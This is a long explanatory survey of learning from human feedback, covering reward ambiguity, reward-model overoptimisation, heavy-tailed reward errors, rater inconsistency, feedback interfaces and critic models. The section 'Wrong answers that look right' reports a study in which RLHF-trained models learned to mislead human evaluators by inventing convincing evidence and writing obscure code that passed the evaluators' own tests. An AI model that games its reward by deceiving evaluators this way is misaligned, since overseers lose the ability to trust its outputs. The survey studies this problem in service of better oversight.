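Take a reader who always finishes padded answers. Perhaps the reader wants information and is bad at skimming. But other explanations fit equally well:

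- The reader wants to do exactly what they are doing, and does it perfectly.
- The reader wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The reader wants to avoid information and always picks the worst way of doing so.

Any reward function can fit any behavior when paired with a suitable planner. Such results are common in learning theory, and a preference for simple explanations usually resolves the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of both.

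The absurd explanations are among the shortest. Any program that describes a planner and a reward function can also compute the person's behavior. A few more lines can define a new reward function that gives one point for whatever the person does and nothing for anything else. They can also define a planner that always picks the action with the most points. This explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

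A person's wants can also be reversed at almost no cost. Define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so a person who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way behaves identically. The program needs only two extra minus signs, and simplicity can't distinguish a wish from its reverse.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. The proofs assume a language that can briefly express operations such as "pick the largest". Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it would have to include many details of human bias, such as how far the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for chocolate.

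*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concludes that learning what people want requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these.

The theorem also applies to feedback, since pressing a thumbs-down button is behavior. A rater who always votes for the answer they think is worse would produce the same data as a rater with opposite tastes who always votes for the answer they think is better. Preference learning rules out the first rater by assuming that people usually choose the answer they think is better. This assumption is also normative, but it is far more plausible than assuming that people approve of whatever they spend time on. Human feedback therefore adds information about the target only because developers accept that votes roughly reflect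 what raters prefer.

### Feedback in the form of a penalty

Feedback and regularisation can look identical in code. *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates* (Chen, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a public official commenting on a model that predicts which project proposals will get funding. The official says that a proposal's chances should increase with population. The developer could incorporate this remark by adding or removing examples in the data, by adding a term to the loss that penalises the model for violating the rule, or by restricting the parameters to search only among models that obey it.

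The same options exist for someone who says that padding should never raise an answer's score:

- **Data.** The developer adds as many invented readings as there are real ones, with padding now reducing reading time by as much as it really increases it. The two effects cancel, and the weight on padding becomes zero.
- **Loss.** The developer penalises the square of the padding weight whenever that weight is positive. A penalty nine times as heavy as the ordinary error reduces the weight from 0.5 to 0.05.
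- **Parameters.** The developer allows only weights of zero or less. The logs still favor a positive weight, so the fit settles at zero.

All three leave the weight on usefulness at 1 and put answer A ahead of answer B. The penalty has the same form as the one in ridge regression, but ridge regression shrinks every weight, whatever the target is. This penalty applies only to padding, because a person objected to it. Where the information comes from matters more here than how it enters the training.

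The remark also contains less information than the comparisons. It rules out rewarding padding but doesn't indicate how much to penalise it, whereas the raters' choices gave a weight of −0.49.

One general remark, such as "no cheese in my recipes", can replace many judgments of individual answers, but someone has to translate it into mathematics. Chen and colleagues point out that this translation is difficult for wishes about social norms or ethics. For such goals, judging individual cases may be the only practical option.

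### Overoptimisation

Training on raters' choices instead of reading time still requires regularisation, because a reward model can also overfit their choices. The backflip researchers regularised their reward model for this reason. Training a policy against the reward model then increases the effect of its remaining errors, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* warns against optimising a reward model too much.

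In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a model can be optimised against a reward model before its true performance gets worse. Their GPT-3-family models are now long out of date, but later work still builds on the paper's curves.

Paying people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges. Its score, called the "gold" score, was the target. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against the proxies in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

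The gold score followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down later. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = 2, one point above where it started. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 148 answers. At d = 4 the gain has disappeared, though the proxy score has kept rising.

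The researchers found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training once on four times as many helped substantially.

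With a stronger KL penalty, training settled at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better. Gao and colleagues compare this effect to stopping training early, and warn that the result may depend on their training settings. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

The penalty determines where on the curve training stops, whereas new human judgments should raise the curve. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if a developer divided training into k rounds and fitted a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each one. Under their formula for reinforcement learning, the final gold score rises by β · d · ln k. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, two rounds instead of one would add about 0.69 points. They did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same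 in every round.

Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer two points above average on the proxy is then, on average, one point above average in gold. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length when extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

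In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the gold model both defined the target and supplied the labels, so the labels were right by definition. They name as their main limitation that this leaves out an important source of error, since human raters can pick an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### Rare but extreme errors

Optimising a noisy proxy can be merely wasteful or harmful, depending on how often very large errors occur. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size increases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial losses, it falls more slowly, so huge errors are rare but not negligible.

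El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens when someone selects the options that score highest on an imperfect measure of a goal. If the measure's errors are normally distributed, scores among the top options remain positively correlated with the goal, but the correlation weakens as the selection narrows. If the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, the correlation among the top options can become negative, so that higher-scoring options tend to be worse. This can happen even with a measure whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, for which their rough rule is to select at least the top 14%.

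In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether a KL penalty protects against such errors. They modelled the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the starting policy and giving no better answers.

A policy does this by making one extremely overrated output slightly more common. In the table, the policy produces an error of at least 1,000 points 1% of the time, or one of at least a million points 0.001% of the time. Either raises the average reward by at least 10 points. The starting policy makes an error larger than x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed example and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed one.

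| Size of error | How often | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the error has a light tail, a gain of 10 points requires a KL divergence of about 10 either way. If the tail is heavy, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the error grows, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, gradually weakening the regularisation penalty keeps improving the answers.

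Kwa and colleagues then used two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a chatbot. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A policy that used the best text from the search 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of reward at a KL divergence of more than 13. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

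These findings seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' curves, because light-tailed, independent errors should not make the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent. In the padding example, padding inflates an answer's reading-time score and also makes the answer worse, so the most overrated answers tend to be bad ones. Kwa and colleagues also mention other possibilities, such as heavier tails in OpenAI's reward models.

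A developer can remove a heavy tail by capping the reward. That would be harmless for many chatbots, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a huge loss. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### How much more feedback helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one that includes both the amount of feedback and the strength of regularisation. They proved that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

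σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true score across answers, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. The remaining symbol, p, is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula contains two separate limits. A policy that stays within a divergence of K can raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information about which answers are good. The other limit depends on the amount of feedback. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of N normally distributed scores is on average at most σ√(2 · ln(1 + N)) above the mean.

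With p at 0.01 and 10,000 comparisons, about 200 of the compared answers are relevant. The natural logarithm of 201 is about 5.3, so allowing a KL divergence above 5.3 can't raise the bound of 3.26σ. Collecting more feedback raises it only slowly:

| Comparisons | Useful KL divergence | Bound on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.26σ |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | 3.46σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.90σ |
| 82 billion | 21.2 | 6.51σ |

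Doubling the bound would therefore take about eight million times as many comparisons. If the developer allows a divergence of only 2, the bound is 2σ whether there are 1,000 comparisons or a million. Aouad and colleagues recommend relaxing the KL limit as the data grows, roughly in line with the logarithm of pM, because a tighter limit wastes feedback and a looser one risks overoptimisation.

The proof treats the answers' scores as independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Real reward models do better when a few features explain many choices. In the padding example, a hundred comparisons were enough to learn something about every padded answer. The proof also assumes that the developer picks pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so it does not cover methods that choose new pairs based on earlier results, as the backflip system did.

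The experiments nevertheless matched the predicted shape. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the true rater, and the researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its choices. For each, they recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and √(ln M) fit clearly better only for the larger models. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

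Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Noise that reverses labels at random gradually averages out, but a bias that raters share does not. Suppose the raters skim and choose the more padded of two equally useful answers 55% of the time, although they would regret the choice if they read carefully. The weight on padding is then +0.20. After 100 comparisons, the estimate could lie between about −0.2 and +0.6, and the developer might suspect something is wrong. After a million, it is almost exactly 0.20, and the reward model reliably favours padding. The same would happen with a shared weakness for flattery. More comparisons of the same kind only make the estimate of the wrong weight more precise, so correcting it requires a different question, different raters or some other evidence about what people want.

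## How the question and the interface change the judgment

Collecting more comparisons won't stop raters who skim from favoring padding, but changing the question or the screen may get them to read more closely. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists what developers must decide before anyone judges an answer, including the criteria, the wording of the instructions, and whether raters give a yes or no, a ranking or a written comment. Technical reports often explain these decisions only partly or not at all. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to the wording or display shifted raters' choices.

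### Whether there is a preference to record

A rater with no opinion still has to click something. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on whatever the question brings to mind. A rater comparing two pasta recipes thinks about time when asked which is better for a weeknight, but about taste when asked which is better for guests. If the rater is asked only which recipe is better, the choice may depend on what they happened to be thinking about. The answer still contains some information about what matters to the rater, but it may change if the question is reworded.

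Raters with firm opinions can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Asking each rater twice won't reveal the problem, because each gives the same answer both times. A developer who treats their disagreement as a difference in values might build three personalized chatbots when a clearer question would have been enough.

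Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two public datasets to see how often raters contradict themselves. In PRISM, where people score chatbots' responses, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person wrote "Hello" to a chatbot and scored its identical friendly reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

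The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes because they could see no basis for a preference. They classified 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt. The last case seemed to be a real opinion that had not yet settled.

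These categories depend partly on the researchers' own view of which topics people can have preferences about. They report that every inconsistency about greetings and thanks was a non-attitude, but that follows almost directly from how they defined the category. They also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how much one person's scores vary between similar requests. Its raters score how harmful a request to a chatbot is, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 281 comparisons of one rater's scores for the two requests in a pair, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to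 override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded in different technical terms.

Some of these differences may be reasonable. In one pair, both requests are about how to find weaknesses in an app. The first says that nobody will exploit them, and the second asks for detailed steps. A rater could consider the second more harmful, or less harmful because it mentions that the user is studying. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent.

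### What happens without the least consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters change the majority verdict in PluriHarms. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and called it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The paper reports that leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests, but its appendix doesn't show how the researchers calculated this figure. According to the appendix, the verdict changed on 17 requests when only the more consistent half of raters voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did.

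In the analysis, the average ratings of the two halves differ by 13.19 points. Keeping only the more consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points, rather than the more than 13 points stated in the abstract.

The less consistent raters were more permissive, so including them makes requests look less harmful, whereas random mistakes would cancel out.

But "consistent" has an unusual meaning here. Because its raters never score the same request twice, PluriHarms groups the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divides the variance of each person's scores within a theme by the variance of random groups of that person's scores. A lower ratio counts as more consistent. Suppose two raters judge five requests about privacy that range from mild to serious. One gives 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If their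 scores on other topics are equally spread out, the second rater counts as far less consistent and is also more permissive, with an average of 50 instead of 94. But the second rater may simply have noticed which requests were mild.

The reversed verdicts show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

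Researchers who question human judgments accept that many ordinary ones are sound, particularly when one response is clearly better than another. Their doubts apply mainly to questions about values and to close calls. Raters can agree very closely on some tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 responses, and the average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967.

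People may not notice when an interface swaps the answer they chose for the one they rejected. Wu had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a new page showed the chosen answer and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. People pointed out only 9% of these 200 swaps. One person had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed the other answer, which claims that Lucifer is a planet, the person praised it as specific and accurate.

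This result means that a fluent written reason is poor evidence that the rater meant the recorded choice, which matters when a developer trains on explanations. The participants may still have had a preference. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, and they may have trusted the website's record over their own memory. Some of the reasons they wrote still fitted their original choice.

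### Ratings, choices and ties

A rater can score each answer separately or choose between two. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared both formats on the same answers. People rated single answers from 1 to 7, and the researchers used the ratings to infer which answer in each pair was preferred. Separately, they asked people to choose the better answer in each pair or mark the two as equal.

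| Result for a pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues report that rating answers separately and choosing between them directly gave inconsistent preferences in about 60% of cases. Most of these inconsistencies involve a tie in one format, which is a much milder disagreement than picking opposite winners. If one answer deserves 6.4 and the other 5.6, a careful rater using whole numbers gives both a 6 but still prefers the first in a direct choice. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

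Some of the remaining conflict may come from differences between people, since the researchers collected the two kinds of judgment independently. Even within a single format, one person's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when just one side called a tie. People also tended to consider the answers in conflicting pairs close in quality.

The format also seems to change what people pay attention to. In one example, people choosing between two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

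The format of the final test can affect which training method seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. People judged the selected answers against those from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers directly, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate from 34% to 45%, and the one trained on ratings raised it to 39%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5 points for the one trained on ratings. The large advantage of training on choices disappeared, though the small lead for ratings could easily be due to chance.

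Later studies suggest that the use of ties depends heavily on the task and the instructions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people marked 39 of 96 pairs (41%) as equally good. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), they called a tie in 22% of 350 ratings. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) compares human and AI tutors, and its participants could answer "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary. The first five participants listed used this option in 5 of 600 judgments (under 1%). The tasks were too different to compare these rates directly, but the low rate in the tutor study probably doesn't mean that almost every pair of tutors differed clearly.

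Discouraging ties makes the data look cleaner. In the study of dialogue agents, two raters agreed 47% of the time when ties counted and 65% when the researchers left them out. Discouraging ties also produces more usable data, because standard preference learning does not handle ties. Bansal and colleagues dropped tied pairs before training on choices, which would have removed 31% of the pairs judged by humans.

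Forcing a choice can also turn a shared habit into an apparent preference. Suppose raters see no difference in 40 of 100 pairs and choose the longer answer in 70% of those. If length does not affect their other choices, the longer answer wins 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50% = 58% of all comparisons. A reward model would score longer answers about 0.32 points higher, although no rater prefers an answer for being longer.

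A tie button records the same verdict for two excellent recipes as for two inedible ones. Separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons would distinguish these cases, and Arena already offers "both bad". A developer couldn't use either verdict to rank the answers, but could treat "both bad" as two thumbs-downs and train on them with KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs.

### Comparing answers claim by claim

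Comparing long answers is hard partly because the reader has to remember one while reading the other. The interface in *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks both answers into short claims. GPT-4 splits a sentence such as "He has written and directed two short films" into one claim about writing and one about directing. The interface shows claims that are less relevant to the user's question in paler gray, and it links similar claims in the two answers with lines labeled with a keyword. The full text stays available.

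The researchers recruited 160 people online, and each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. All ten questions came from a public Anthropic dataset, and none needed expert knowledge. People agreed with the dataset's existing labels 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display, but took an average of 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. The gain in agreement rose to 6.4 points when the researchers excluded answers given with full confidence.

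Because guessing would already be right 50% of the time, the 4.7-point gain, from 61.6% to 66.3%, roughly doubles the information each choice gives about the label, from about 0.04 bits to about 0.08. This assumes both answers are equally likely to be the labeled winner. Spending the extra 18 seconds therefore gives more information per second of judging if an ordinary comparison takes longer than about 18 seconds, which is likely for long texts.

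That calculation treats the existing labels as correct, but they are themselves crowdworkers' choices. According to Wu, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on this dataset only about 63% of the time. The higher figure for DxHF could mean that people understood the answers better, or only that the interface brought them closer to the typical opinion. The result may also depend on the choice of questions, since there were only ten.

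Shi and colleagues also tested versions without the links or without the gray shading on 36 people. Agreement with the labels was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without links and 63% without shading. With 108 judgments per version, these differences are too small to show which feature helps.

DxHF suits questions about facts and tasks, but its designers say it does not suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole. One participant warned that analyzing the claims could mislead anyone who hadn't also read the full answers. Letting software decide which claims matter could also lead raters to make the same mistake. If the relevance model fades a warning about hot oil, for example, they may all overlook it.

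### Why users find it hard to say what is wrong

Free text lets people describe a fault that no button covers, but few users write any, and those who do often write only "wrong" or "try again". For *Feedback by Design* (2026), Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 people to find out why. Eleven regularly used chatbots for complex work such as coding and research, and five used them mostly for simple questions.

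They identified four barriers, each with one part that comes from the chatbot and one that comes from the user:

| Barrier | What the chatbot does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Loses track of the goal | Starts a new chat or gives up |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources | Skips checking them |
| Communication | Asks no clarifying questions | Can't put the problem into words |
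| Informativeness | Leaves things out or changes too much | Gives too little detail |

Vague feedback from users and poor revisions by chatbots make each other worse. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter, and it also rewrites the opening, which the user liked. The user types "no, try again", and the chatbot has to guess which change was unwelcome. After a few rounds the user fixes the letter by hand, and the chatbot's developer never learns what was wrong. The less experienced interviewees often gave up because they didn't know they could correct a chatbot.

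Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with aids for each barrier. The paper counts six aids but describes seven:

- Users can highlight a passage as good or bad and comment on it, much like the marked passages that developers use for training.
- They can undo a step without starting a new chat.
- A side panel asks questions to help turn a vague complaint into a specific request.
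- Buttons store instructions that users give often.
- The system suggests improvements to a comment before the user sends it.
- The chatbot can explain how it interpreted a comment.
- Users can view two versions of an answer side by side.

Twenty people each wrote two texts, such as a fellowship application, and spent at least 20 minutes on each. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other. The researchers then coded every message in which a participant evaluated or corrected the chatbot's work.

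| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that refers to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that says what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Feedback that is clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the text, out of 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Feeling of productivity, out of 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 |

Because everyone used both systems, a test with 20 people can detect large changes in what they write. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in feedback specifying what to change is roughly 16 to 34 percentage points. For feedback that refers to the goal, it is 5 to 47 points, so there was clearly some improvement, but its size is very uncertain. For clear wording, it is about −10 to +24 points, so the aids may have made no difference or helped a lot.

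The extra length is also hard to interpret because some of it may come from the highlighted passage, which FeedbackGPT adds to the user's message. Nine of the 20 participants still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

Participants didn't rate their finished texts much higher, so better feedback did not clearly lead to better work in these short sessions. Most participants came from technology companies and universities, and all of them were writing rather than coding or editing images. The study is good evidence that an interface can get such people to write more specific feedback, but it doesn't show whether that feedback would improve a model, because the researchers didn't train one on the comments.

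### Choosing what to ask

People can judge only a tiny fraction of a model's outputs, so the system has to choose which ones to show them. Showing random pairs wastes time on comparisons whose result the reward model can already predict. The backflip system showed people the pairs on which several copies of its reward model disagreed most.

Suppose three copies have learned from the same few recipe comparisons. The table shows the probability each assigns to a rater choosing the first recipe in a new pair.

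| New pair | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly identical recipes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| With cheese or without | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| Edible or burnt | 99% | 97% | 95% | 97% | 0.01 bits |

The last column measures how much the answer should reveal about which copy is right. If H(p) is the average information in an answer that has probability p, then

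H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

expected information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

For the cheese pair, the average prediction is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. The copies' values of H are 0.47, 1 and 0.47. Their average is 0.65, and subtracting it from the first term leaves 0.35 bits. For the nearly identical recipes, both terms are 1, so the difference is 0 and the question is useless, even though nobody can predict the answer. A system that only selected for average predictions near 50% would rate these two questions equally.

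The system therefore asks about cheese. If the copies started out equally credible and the rater picks the recipe with cheese, their new credibilities are proportional to 90, 50 and 10. The first copy's credibility rises from 33% to 60%, and the third's falls to 7%.

This update assumes that the rater has an opinion. If the rater doesn't care about cheese and clicks at random, the first copy still rises to 60% half the time, and the system learns a preference that the rater doesn't have. The questions that divide the copies may often be hard for people too. Letting raters decline a question, as the backflip system did, is a simple protection.

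Wrong answers to close comparisons can be especially damaging. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained a small reward model on the result. The model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels when the reversed pairs were those with the smallest differences in score, and 23% when they were those with the largest. A developer who selects close comparisons should therefore have several people judge each one, or ask the same person again later.

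### When the system asks and when people speak up

The timing of a question can matter as much as its content. In October 2026, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues at Germany's DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security reported an experiment on whether a robot should ask for feedback or wait for people to offer it (*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Participants sorted objects by color in a virtual workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates around them and two other robots crossed its path.

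The participants pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down to judge whether the robot kept enough distance. For 21 of them, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to a conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Afterwards, everyone filled in questionnaires about how safe they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

People whom the system prompted for feedback gave an average of 9.2 judgments each, compared with 5.2 from people who chose when to give it. The researchers found no clear difference in mental effort. Of the prompted judgments, 93% were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones. The unprompted group therefore gave about twice as many thumbs-downs per person (roughly 1.2, compared with 0.6), despite giving less feedback overall.

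The unprompted judgments also matched people's feelings of safety better. Participants who later reported feeling less safe had given more thumbs-downs, and this relationship was clearly stronger in the group that chose when to give feedback. There was weaker evidence that unprompted feedback also depended more on how close the robot came to hitting the participant. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that a prompted person judges the last few seconds, while the worrying moment may have come earlier.

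The design may have exaggerated the difference. The prompt appeared just as the robot finished a delivery, which could have put people in a good mood. The robots also stopped automatically before a collision, so a participant who took the question literally could always answer that the distance had been sufficient. Both groups saw the same question, but someone who opens it without being prompted has probably just noticed something.

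The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback. Some of them may have felt safe and seen no reason to press the button, and a system that waits for complaints can't tell them apart from people who were too busy to complain. Occasional prompts could help separate the two groups, and a button that is always available would catch moments the prompts miss. The researchers did not test this combination, and their robots did not learn from the feedback, so we still don't know which method would train a safer robot.

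## Who can give usable feedback

Feedback is usable for training when the rater can see the error, judges it by the intended standard, judges consistently, and expresses the judgment in a form that training can use. The table shows how a rater could fail to meet each of these four conditions after a chatbot says that dried spaghetti cooks in one minute.

| Condition | How a rater could fail it |
|---|---|
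| Sees the error | Has never cooked pasta and believes the answer |
| Judges by the intended standard | Rewards a friendly tone when the question is about accuracy |
| Judges consistently | Rejects the answer on Monday and accepts it on Friday |
| Gives feedback in a usable form | Writes only "hmm, not sure" |

Raters don't need to know anything about machine learning, because the training software computes how to change the model's parameters. The designers who drew boxes on web pages, for example, only had to know design. Raters may need to know about a subject such as cooking, law or medicine, though, and they need time to use that knowledge.

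Developers can design the task so that annotators give usable feedback. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), annotators criticize a model's description of a video. Their critique has to guide the model to the final description, so it must be accurate, cover every error and explain how to fix each one.

### Wrong answers that look right

Training on human approval can make errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the work of two small language models before and after such training. One model read passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about each passage, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.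 The other model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

The researchers trained the reading model with two different reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the other on users' votes on Arena. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests of their own.

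| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people accepted | Verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The increases in accepted wrong answers, which the paper's summary gives as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are in percentage points. In relative terms, people accepted wrong answers about 60% more often on both tasks. The models' answers were hardly more correct than before.

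Harder questions can't explain the increase, because the researchers counted only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions for both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

In the first row, people did worse than a coin toss. Adding more raters would not fix this. If each rater independently has a 41.5% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote of three raters is right 37% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 is right only about 4% of the time.

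The trained reading model made more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the evaluators relied more on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to recognize as wrong.

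When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. The three-minute time limit probably mattered too. Reading one passage at an ordinary speed takes about fifteen minutes, so nobody could check an argument thoroughly in the time allowed. The study shows what can happen when raters lack the time to see an error, but it doesn't show that careful raters would fall for the same answers.

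### Help from other models

If raters can't find the errors alone, a second model can point them out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on code written by ChatGPT.

Training a critic raises the same difficulty, because raters have to know whether its criticism is right. OpenAI's contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. When they then ranked several critiques of the altered code, they already knew what a good critique had to mention. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and trained CriticGPT against it.

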